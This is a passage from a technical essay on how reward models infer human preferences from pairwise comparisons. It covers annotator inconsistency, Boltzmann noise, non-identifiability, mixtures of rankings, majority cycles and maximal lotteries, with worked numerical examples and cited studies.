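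Some of the 24 failures to repeat may not have been reversals, because a participant who said "about the same" the second time apparently counted as disagreeing with their first answer. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the main dataset. If ties were as common the second time, they would account for more than half of the failures. But the researchers had selected pairs with large differences in content, and the participants were judging answers to their own questions, so hired annotators who compare two similar answers on an unfamiliar subject might well repeat themselves less often.

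An agreement rate of 68% between two rounds of answers fits two accounts of a person's preferences. In the first, the person picks a given response from each pair with probability $p$ each time, so two answers agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.68 gives $p=0.8$, or a utility gap of about 1.4 on every pair. In the second, the person has a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the rest. The first account implies a real utility behind every answer, while the second implies no preference to find on most pairs. A third round of answers wouldn't separate them, since both predict that all three answers agree 52% of the time. A fourth would, because the answers would split two against two on 15% of the pairs under the first account and 24% under the second.

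How we judge a reward model depends on which reading is right. The model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of people outside its training data, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models. If every strong preference is an 85-to-15 split, which would produce the observed 74% agreement, a perfect predictor would be right 85% of the time and the new model falls well short. If about half of these preferences are fixed and the rest are random, no predictor could beat 74%, and the model is close to that limit. Its success with new people suggests that they have some preferences in common.

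A second small dataset concerns similarity instead of preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two AI responses were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their overall rating exactly in 16 of 24 cases, although matching a rating exactly is harder than choosing the same side twice. When the two responses were identical, they gave the top rating in 46 of 48 cases, which fits the idea that errors become rare when the answer is obvious. Estimating a repeat rate to within five percentage points would take roughly 330 independent comparisons, more than three times as many as these two datasets have together.

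In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) proposes a way to measure an annotator's consistency without calling them back. Calling annotators back costs money and adds errors from fatigue and distraction. Instead, the annotator compares all three pairs among three items, and the researcher checks for cycles. The check is weak when annotators must choose a side, because six of the eight possible answer patterns are transitive, so someone answering at random would pass 75% of the time. If ties are allowed, this falls to 48%.

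Amidei also warns against counting every cycle as a mistake, since the annotator may have switched criteria. Broad instructions, such as to judge overall quality, make this more likely, and participants in the repeat study judged which answer they preferred overall. Some of the judgements that changed after three days may have been sound by a different standard.

### Boltzmann rationality and the missing scale

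To recover a utility from imperfect choices, a developer has to assume something about how people err. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options with exponentially higher probability. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe it as the most popular model of random choice for inferring what people want. For two options it gives

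$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sigma\big(k\,(u_A-u_B)\big),$$

where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the person's utilities and $k$ is a parameter for how reliably they choose. (The usual letter for it is $\beta$, which already stands for the price of moving the policy.) At $k=0$ the person chooses at random. As $k$ grows, their choices approach perfection. If A is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time at $k=1$ and 95% of the time at $k=3$.

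Choices reveal only the product of $k$ and the utility gap. Someone with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and $k=1$ behaves exactly like someone with utilities of 20, 10 and 0 and $k=0.1$, who cares ten times as much but judges less carefully. The Bradley-Terry model resolves this ambiguity by setting $k$ to 1, so it measures utility in units of the person's own noise. Sun and colleagues write that the noise constants can be absorbed into the utility values.

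For one person this does little harm. The order of the options stays the same whatever positive value $k$ has, and a developer can correct the overall scale by adjusting the weight of the penalty for moving the policy, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to that weight. Pooling people with different values of $k$ causes more trouble. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 1, but the first has $k=2$ and the second has $k=0.5$. The first picks A 88% of the time, the second picks it 38% of the time, and the pooled votes split 63% for A and 37% for B. The fit puts A ahead by 0.53, even though both annotators care equally, because the first judges more carefully. The developer can't detect this without an outside measure of how much each person cares.

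Noise has one advantage, since without it choices wouldn't reveal the gaps at all. Chan and colleagues construct a family of two-option choices in which flawless choices reveal nothing about the person's utility, while Boltzmann-rational ones identify it exactly. They found a similar effect in a simulated driving task with four possible utilities. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so an observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when speed mattered a great deal, which revealed that preference. The observer can benefit from the driver's imperfect planning only by knowing how it is imperfect.

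### Why behaviour alone doesn't separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that, without further assumptions, an observer cannot work out from a person's behaviour both what they want and how they err. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

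Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This can be proved in one line by defining a planner that produces the given behaviour whatever the person wants. Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The observer can't find a safe course for an AI system either, because whatever course the system follows, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

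Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann test whether that works here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at every moment, and always succeeds.
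- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at every moment, and always fails.

Each of these explanations needs a description of the behaviour plus a few instructions. Every other explanation also has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to specify how much larger and why. The claim that realistic explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. The whole argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is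 very short.

A further result doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we start with the true explanation, reverse everything the person wants, and add an instruction for the planner to reverse its input first, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The running example shows what is at stake. The fitted scores were 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B, which with $k=1$ predict that A beats B 63% of the time. Now reverse the utilities, giving −0.27 to A and 0.27 to B, and set $k=-1$, so that the person tends to pick what they like less. The prediction for A against B is

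$$\sigma\big(-1\times(-0.27-0.27)\big)=\sigma(0.54)\approx 63\%.$$

The other two predictions match as well, so no number of further votes could provide evidence for one account over the other. The optimal policy calculated earlier produces A 93% of the time under the first account and B 93% of the time under the second.

The same problem arises with errors more believable than people choosing backwards. Suppose 60% of votes favour a long answer over a short one, a gap of 0.4 in log-odds. The long answer may be better by 0.4, or the short answer may be better by 0.1 while length sways annotators by 0.5. Both accounts fit the votes perfectly, so a developer has to decide on other grounds whether a taste for length is a want or a mistake.

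Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions. They observe that people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, and infer that people must share such assumptions. They hope that a few of these assumptions, combined with data, will be enough.

### What happens when the error model is wrong

The assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters a lot how much damage a slightly wrong one does. Most research on this is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from a person's sequence of actions instead of from comparisons.

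Chan and colleagues tested systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, excessive optimism and aversion to losses. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true utility or can choose which bias that person has. When the learner treated these biases as Boltzmann noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. The learner assumes they saw both, and concludes that the further reward can't be worth much more. Because the person makes the same mistake every time, watching for longer makes the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

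Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors are harmless. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best course of action if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their remaining mistakes. It is guaranteed to recover the full order of the options only if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the learner is wrong about, at most, the value of $k$. For example, if someone picks the best of three options 60% of the time, the middle one 10% of the time, and the worst 30% of the time because it is more noticeable, the learner will rank the best option first but put the other two in the wrong order. Assuming flawless choice is riskier still, because *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)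 confirms that a learner that does so has no guarantee under any departure from that assumption.

These results separate harmless errors from harmful ones but don't measure how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, address this with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the two functions rank all courses of action identically. They prove that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a distance close to 1. In the simplest example, a near tie, a person would pick A over B 50.5% of the time, but a slight bias lowers this to 49.5% and reverses the inferred order.

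People may split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, in which case choosing the worse one loses little utility. But they may also split evenly because they can't judge a large difference, such as whether a long proof contains a fatal error. Their choices alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

Skalse and Abate also show that a small mistake about how much a person discounts the future can lead to large errors. Suppose the person values a reward one step away at 90% of an immediate one, while the learner assumes 91%. Suppose also that the learner's estimate of the person's utility wrongly includes an extra gain of 91 now and an extra loss of 100 at the next step. At the learner's rate these cancel, so the estimate still fits the person's behaviour. At the person's real rate they add up to 1, and multiplying both by a million makes them outweigh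 everything the person actually wants. A learner that favours small rewards would avoid this particular error, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may preserve some guarantees. The result also matters less for comparisons between two finished responses, which involve no later steps to discount, than for AI systems that learn from long sequences of actions.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They begin with a similar warning. For any dataset of continuous actions, they can construct a person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they like, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Their construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset and almost nowhere else, which they consider unlikely in practice.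 They then show that if both the person and the model satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

$$\frac{2}{c}\times(\text{average KL divergence between the person and the model}).$$

Roughly, the condition requires that once raising a reward parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

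For the Bradley-Terry formula, $c$ can be no larger than $p(1-p)$ on the most lopsided pair. The multiplier $2/c$ is about 10 if that pair splits 73 to 27, and over 2,000 if it splits 99.9 to 0.1. Small errors in the human model can therefore badly distort the size of a gap when choices are nearly unanimous. Suppose the true gap is 7, so that people should pick the better response 99.9% of the time, but they click at random 2% of the time. The observed rate falls by only one percentage point, to 98.9%, but the fitted gap drops from 7 to 4.5. Near an even split, a one-point error barely changes the size of the gap but can reverse the order of the two responses.

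Hong and colleagues also tested their idea on people. Ten volunteers steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and many crashed because they didn't allow enough for gravity. The learner had to infer the pad's position from their steering. Its error shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model of the pilot from near-perfect towards an imitation of the volunteers. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, and the researchers already knew what behaviour they were moving the model towards. A model that is nearly right but wrong in an unfavourable direction might do worse.

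Skalse and Abate object to several of these choices. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true. They also don't establish when log-concavity holds, and their own paper includes a simple navigation problem in which it fails. They measure error by the squared distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite order. The two papers are compatible, since Skalse and Abate describe the worst case and Hong and colleagues describe an average under favourable conditions, but a developer can't easily check which case applies.

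### Whether modest assumptions are enough

A defender of the error view can accept all of this and reply that developers need only assume that annotators are right more often than wrong, without knowing how they err. That assumption rules out the person who chooses backwards, and Skalse and Abate's first result shows that a similar condition is enough to find the best option. Simulations by Chan and colleagues add some support. In many of them, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. Even a learner that modelled the wrong kind of shortsightedness did better.

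It is still a substantial assumption that people are right more often than wrong. It fails for the long and short answers above if length sways annotators by 0.5, because the majority then picks the worse answer. It also failed for many of the volunteers with the spacecraft, whose most common manoeuvres led to a crash. The learner improved there because the researchers gave it an accurate model of the volunteers' mistakes. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge.

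Even where the assumption holds, it gives developers only the order of the responses. The training objective also needs the sizes of the gaps in utility between them. Those depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which a modest assumption does not specify.

The running example challenges the assumption more directly. If there are enough votes to rule out chance, someone who believes in a real utility has to say that the majority is wrong about at least one pair in the cycle. The votes don't show which pair. The Bradley-Terry fit overrules two of the three majorities, but a shared error on any single pair would explain the cycle equally well, and each choice of pair leads to a different order. The error explanation holds up only if there is outside evidence about where people go wrong, or if cycles like this disappear when one person judges the same options repeatedly. Psychologists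 have tested the second possibility in the laboratory.

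## The view that contradictions come from mixing several consistent preferences

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses an invented story to show how consistent preferences can look cyclic. Jim, a graduate student, meets his adviser three times a week, and each time he offers her a choice of two places on campus. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the business library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, next to the library on Wednesdays, and across the street from the coffee shop on Fridays, so her ranking of the three places is different on each day.

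Her rankings have the same pattern as those of the three colleagues choosing lunch, but she holds all three herself. If Jim assumed that she had a single ranking and sometimes made mistakes, he would expect her majority choices to be transitive. They aren't, so he would wrongly conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

The same thing can happen with different people, moods or criteria, which are all forms of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility as $u(y,z)$, where $y$ is the response and $z$ is whatever is missing from the data, such as the day of the week in the adviser's case. The share of votes for A over B is the probability that $u(A,z)>u(B,z)$ when $z$ is drawn at random, with ties counting half.

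Because $z$ can also be a momentary error, the error view is a special case of this framework. A developer should average out contradictions that are errors, but averaging those that come from different days, people or criteria destroys information that could be useful. For example, someone who knew which day it was could predict all of the adviser's choices.

### The triangle inequality

Mixtures of consistent rankings can produce majority cycles, but they can't produce every set of percentages. Take one ranking of A, B and C. Count 1 if it puts A above B, add 1 if it puts B above C, and subtract 1 if it puts A above C. A ranking that earns both of the first two points must also put A above C, so its total is $1+1-1=1$. Any other ranking earns at most one point to begin with. No ranking can exceed 1, so the average over a mixture of rankings can't either:

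$$P(A\text{ over }B)+P(B\text{ over }C)-P(A\text{ over }C)\le 1.$$

This is called the triangle inequality. Because $P(A\text{ over }C)=1-P(C\text{ over }A)$, it is the same as requiring the three percentages around the loop to add up to at most 200%. Applying it to the reverse loop shows that they must also add up to at least 100%.

In the running example, 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 40% prefer A to C. Since $0.8+0.6-0.4=1$, the example meets the limit exactly, which determines how many annotators hold each ranking. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB (best first) have a total of 1, so every annotator must hold one of these. The 20% who prefer B to A must hold BCA, and the 40% who prefer C to B must hold CAB. The other 40% hold ABC.

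Regenwetter and colleagues contrast Jim's adviser with Bob's, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but $0.9+0.9-0.7=1.1$, which exceeds the limit of 1 for someone who always follows a ranking, even if the ranking changes. Given his other two rates, such a person would have to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The excess also gives a minimum for how often his preferences are cyclic. The probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and C over A sum to at most 2 for a person with consistent preferences, and to 3 for a person whose preferences follow that cycle. For Bob's adviser the sum is $0.9+0.9+0.3=2.1$, so his preferences must be cyclic at least 10% of the time.

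*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) states that majority preferences can form a cycle even when everyone's own preferences are consistent, and can be transitive even when some people's are not. The paper adds that for up to five options, the triangle inequalities fully describe the percentages that mixtures of rankings can produce. Larger sets need further conditions.

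Passing the test on three options is weak evidence of consistency, because three percentages picked at random would pass two times in three. The test also can't distinguish mixing from error. Every draw of noise in a random utility model puts the options in some order, so the Bradley-Terry model, which is a random utility model, is a mixture of rankings and always passes. Regenwetter and colleagues found few violations when they applied the inequalities to data from earlier experiments on cyclic choice, but that result is compatible with both views.

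The derivation also assumes the same mixture for every pair. Jim's adviser would break the limit if Jim always offered her A and B on Mondays, B and C on Wednesdays, and C and A on Fridays. She could then choose in the same circle every week, with a sum of 3, while always following that day's ranking. Something similar can happen in training data if different groups of annotators judge different pairs, or if the criterion depends on the pair, as it did for the flat-hunter who switched between price and size. A violation therefore shows that no fixed mixture produced the votes, but not that any one person held a cyclic preference at any one moment.

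### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a change to the reward model that makes some of this hidden context visible. In distributional preference learning, the model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the predicted probability that annotators prefer A to B is

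$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it predicts 64%. In the other, categorical version, the model gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak. Training is by maximum likelihood, as before.

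A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge that response. Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with $r^2$, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response.

They tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the training data didn't record which criterion they had used. With the bell-curve version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness half alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness half alone and 0.53 for both together. With the categorical version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower $r^2$ for the mixed data, but a single value is hard to interpret on its own,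 since 0.53 was the bell-curve result for the mixed data and the categorical result for an unmixed half.

The researchers then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each prompt had one safe response and one harmful one, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also counted how often each model, given two responses to an ordinary prompt, gave the higher score to the one annotators had judged more helpful.

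| Reward model | Training data | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

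The cautious scores use the 1st percentile of each distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, this is about $\mu-2.33s$. A response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore scores −1.33, while one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores about 0.03. A response that is helpful but harmful scores high on one criterion and low on the other, so its distribution is wide, which lowers its cautious score.

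All of the improvement came from caution. Both new models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did when judged by their mean scores. The researchers scored ready-made pairs in 2023 and didn't train a chatbot on the results, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems. Caution makes sense when one of the criteria is harm, but a developer may not want it when annotators disagree about whether an answer should be blunt or gentle, because it then favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

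The method doesn't recover the groups behind the disagreement, because it draws the two scores in each comparison independently. Among the lunch colleagues, Ana's high score for Thai food goes with a low score for Greek, and independent draws lose that connection. The bell-curve version always predicts a majority for the response with the higher mean, so it can't represent a majority cycle. The categorical version can represent some cycles, but with independent draws the three majorities in a cycle can't all exceed about 62%, and the colleagues' majorities are each 67%.

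A mixture of Bradley-Terry models keeps the connection. It assumes several types of judge, each with a complete set of scores, and averages their choice probabilities:

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\sum_k w_k\,\sigma\big(r_k(A)-r_k(B)\big),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $r_k$ is that type's scores. With three types, this can match the running example as closely as we like. The idea predates language models. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) used it to sort the users of a service into types from a few comparisons each.

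Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted such mixtures, with an added chance of random answers, to repeated choices by seven language models. They also fitted them to human answers to the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a runaway car should hit. They counted types with a measure that gives less weight to smaller types. It gives 2.9 for the 40-40-20 population in the running example, and about 2.6 for the human answers.

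Although this result suggests several consistent moral outlooks, a mixture can also fit well because it describes systematic errors. In the same study, it took about three orderings to explain the answers that one language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave about which of two American cities has more people. That question has one right answer, so the extra orderings presumably captured patterns in the model's mistakes rather than different values. In Chawla and colleagues' simulations, the method also recovered the types less reliably once there were five.

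### What single answers hide

Suppose that annotators split evenly on all three pairs. They might all be indifferent, or half might rank the responses A, B, C and half C, B, A. Any other ranking paired equally with its reverse would also produce even splits. There are six possible rankings, so a population has five free proportions, but the votes supply only three percentages, which is generally too few to determine the proportions. The running example was an exception because its percentages were exactly at the limit.

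With three responses, a developer can work out what share of annotators holds each ranking by asking each annotator about two of the three pairs, chosen at random. An annotator with consistent preferences who prefers A to B and B to C must rank the responses A, B, C. Each of the other five rankings is likewise implied by its own pair of answers.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for unlimited numbers of responses. It describes each response by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, and a person's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its features. With one comparison question per person, a developer can recover the population's average weights and so find the response with the highest average utility. This works because each person tends to say yes to questions that point in the direction of their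 own weights. If the developer averages the directions of many random questions, counting each by its share of yes votes, the result points in the direction of the population's average weights.

But one comparison per person can't show how people vary around that average. If two people with exactly opposite weights join the population, every question gets one more yes and one more no, whatever those weights are. A pair who disagree about politics therefore changes the totals in the same way as a pair who disagree about humour. With two comparisons per person, the developer can see which answers tend to come from the same person, and Ge and colleagues prove that this is enough to recover the entire distribution of weights.

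Ge and colleagues' claim about averages seems to conflict with other work. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average reward. The results differ because Ge and colleagues make two further assumptions. They give every person's list of weights the same overall magnitude, which rules out a person who cares more about everything than others do, and they assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. Both assumptions are hard to defend for real annotators. This doesn't weaken the negative half of their result, because anything that is impossible when the developer can choose questions freely is also impossible when the choice is restricted.

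Developers can also ask richer questions, such as which of all three responses is best. In the running example, A gets 40% of these first choices, C gets 40% and B gets 20%. In the ordinary two-way votes, 80% of annotators prefer A to B. These annotators either put A first or rank the responses C, A, B, so the share with the ranking C, A, B is $0.8-0.4=0.4$. Similar subtractions give the shares for the other five rankings, and the method works for any population. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a more general result, that best-of-three questions identify nearly everything about a population under suitable assumptions. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that two-way labels can mix subpopulations so that they can't be separated, and that developers need "ternary" or other richer feedback.

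Asking how strongly people feel also helps. Ge and colleagues show that a single answer per person is enough if it records whether the preference is strong, for almost any definition of "strong". Two groups with opposing preferences about bluntness will report strong preferences when the responses differ in bluntness, but not when they differ only in length. Indifferent annotators won't report strong preferences in either case. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much apparent disagreement comes from lasting differences and how much comes from forced choices that don't allow answers like "neither".

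Most existing data don't include even two linked answers per person. Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't keep annotator identifiers, though these take almost no space to store, so votes from the same person can't be linked. In public voting, the problem is more that people cast few votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. That might be enough to estimate how large the groups are, but it is much too little to say with confidence which group a given user belongs to. Tailoring a chatbot to give blunt answers to the people who like them requires identifying each user's group.

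### How often majorities form cycles

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that mixing the consistent rankings of as few as three annotators almost certainly produces a majority cycle somewhere in the pool as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, every ranking is equally likely and annotators choose independently.

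Three annotators can rank three responses in $6^3=216$ combinations, and 12 of these, or 1 in 18, give a majority cycle. If we divide a larger pool of $n$ responses into separate sets of three, the chance that no set contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{n/3}$, which shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. The chance of at least one cycle is then about 44% with 30 responses, 85% with 99 and 99.7% with 300. The true chances are higher, because this calculation ignores sets of three that overlap.

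Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will fail to represent human preferences with high probability. This is true in the strict sense that a single cycle prevents any set of scores from matching every majority, but the scores can still match most of them. When three annotators rank responses at random, the expected share of cyclic triples is 1 in 18, whether the pool contains ten responses or ten thousand. For three responses and a large population, Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a cycle.

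Liu and colleagues agree that it is often unrealistic to assume annotators rank responses at random. They extend the proof to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights can differ within fixed bounds.

This is more realistic in one way, since better responses tend to rank higher. But under the Luce model, the probability that an annotator puts A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of A's and B's weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. So in a large enough population drawn from this model, the majorities are transitive and a reward model fits the percentages perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel's majorities differ from the population's by chance.

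For example, if A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than once in a thousand times. Liu and colleagues' result still holds for a panel of 101, because their constants depend on the number of annotators, and a large enough pool of responses will contain many with almost equal weights. The error view predicts cycles among such responses, and these cycles do little harm, at least if close weights mean that people care little which response they get.

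The Luce model therefore leaves out the lasting groups that the mixing view is about, since its annotators differ only by independent draws from one shared set of weights. Such groups can make cycles either more or less common. The cycle in the running example persists as the panel grows because the population itself is split 40-40-20. But if annotators care only about length and each prefers the response closer to a personal ideal, the majority between any two responses always agrees with the annotator whose ideal is the median. That annotator is consistent, so majority cycles are impossible, no matter how many responses there are or how much people disagree.

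Real annotators probably fall somewhere between these cases, and where they fall may depend on the prompt. People may disagree about a summary mainly over its length, but about a moral question over several things. To find out, a developer would need many annotators to compare all three pairs in the same sets of three responses, with a record of who made each judgement.

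## The view that some preferences are cyclic and should be kept so

On the mixing view, a cycle comes from several consistent rankings. But a person can also make cyclic choices by applying one rule, on one occasion, without making a mistake. If so, the cycle is what the person prefers, and replacing it with the nearest set of scores misrepresents their preferences to the AI system.

### A sensible rule that produces a cycle

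The flat-hunter who switched between price and size followed such a rule, and someone judging AI answers could do the same. Suppose a judge rates answers to a technical question out of 100 for accuracy and out of 10 for clarity. Because the accuracy ratings are rough, the judge chooses the more accurate of two answers only if they differ by more than five points in accuracy, and otherwise chooses the clearer one.

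| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 9 |
| Middling | 84 | 7 |
| Technical | 88 | 5 |

The plain answer is clearer than the middle one, and the middle one is clearer than the technical one, but the technical one is more accurate than the plain one.

The judge would repeat these choices every time, so random error can't explain the cycle. A fixed mixture of rankings can't explain it either, because the three probabilities around the loop add up to 300%, and under a mixture they can't add up to more than 200%.

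Someone who believes in a single utility function could reply that two gaps of four points make a gap of eight, and that the judge is wrong to ignore them. Bower and Balzano (2020) take a similar view in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*. In their model, people compare two items only on the features that differ most, which can produce systematic cycles. They assume that a person who ranked all the items at once would use every feature, and treat that ranking as the true one.

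To find such a ranking for our judge, we need to know how many points of accuracy one point of clarity is worth. If it is worth three, the totals are 107 for plain, 105 for middling and 103 for technical, so the judge's only mistake was to prefer technical to plain. If it is worth one, the totals are 89, 91 and 93, and both decisions based on clarity were mistakes. We can't work out the rate from the judge's choices, and the judge may not have one.

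Bower and Balzano also cite data on how compact people find the shapes of US legislative districts. One district beat a second 100% of the time and the second beat a third 67% of the time, but the first beat the third only 70% of the time. If each district had a fixed score, the first should have beaten the third at least as often as it beat the second. This suggests that people used different criteria for different pairs. The preferences don't form a cycle, however, and a mixture of rankings could also produce these numbers, since $1+0.67-0.70$ is less than 1. Ever since a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, researchers have disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences.

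### Strength of preference as a function of two options

If cycles are real, we can describe preferences with a function of two options, $v(x,y)$, which says how strongly the person prefers $x$ to $y$. (Here $x$ and $y$ are both options.) The only requirement is that

$$v(x,y)=-v(y,x),$$

so the strength of preference between an option and itself is zero.

Utility is the special case $v(x,y)=u(x)-u(y)$. It applies exactly when strengths add up along a chain, so that $v(x,y)+v(y,z)=v(x,z)$ for any three options. The strengths against any one reference option can then serve as the utilities, just as log-odds could serve as scores when every cycle sum was zero. The judge's preferences don't add up this way. If each has a strength of 1, the two steps from plain to technical add up to 2, but the direct comparison gives −1.

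*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to a generalisation of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the standard theory of choice between lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes). The generalised function is "bilinear", meaning that the strength of preference between two lotteries is the average strength over all the pairs of outcomes they might produce. This matters because, even when a cycle leaves no best option, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats.

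### The maximal lottery

Return to the running example, in which A beats B with 80% of the votes, B beats C with 60% and C beats A with 60%. Let $v$ be the margin of victory, which is 0.6 for A over B and 0.2 for each of the other two. A maximal lottery picks the responses with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ such that its average margin against every response is at least zero:

$$\begin{aligned}
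\text{against A:}\quad & 0.2\,p_C-0.6\,p_B\ge 0,\\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.6\,p_A-0.2\,p_C\ge 0,\\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.2\,p_B-0.2\,p_A\ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The conditions are $p_C\ge 3p_B$, $3p_A\ge p_C$ and $p_B\ge p_A$. All three can hold only if $p_A=p_B$ and $p_C=3p_A$, so the maximal lottery is 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. In any cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because B, the only response that beats it, loses heavily to A.

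A has the highest fitted score, so with a weak penalty for changing the policy, the trained system gives A almost every time. A system that always gave C would beat it with 60% of the votes, whereas no system can get more than 50% against the lottery. But against a response picked at random from the three, A wins 57% of the time, counting a comparison with itself as a tie, and the lottery wins only 50%. The results differ because the scores measure how well a response does against the pool, while the lottery is chosen to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent.

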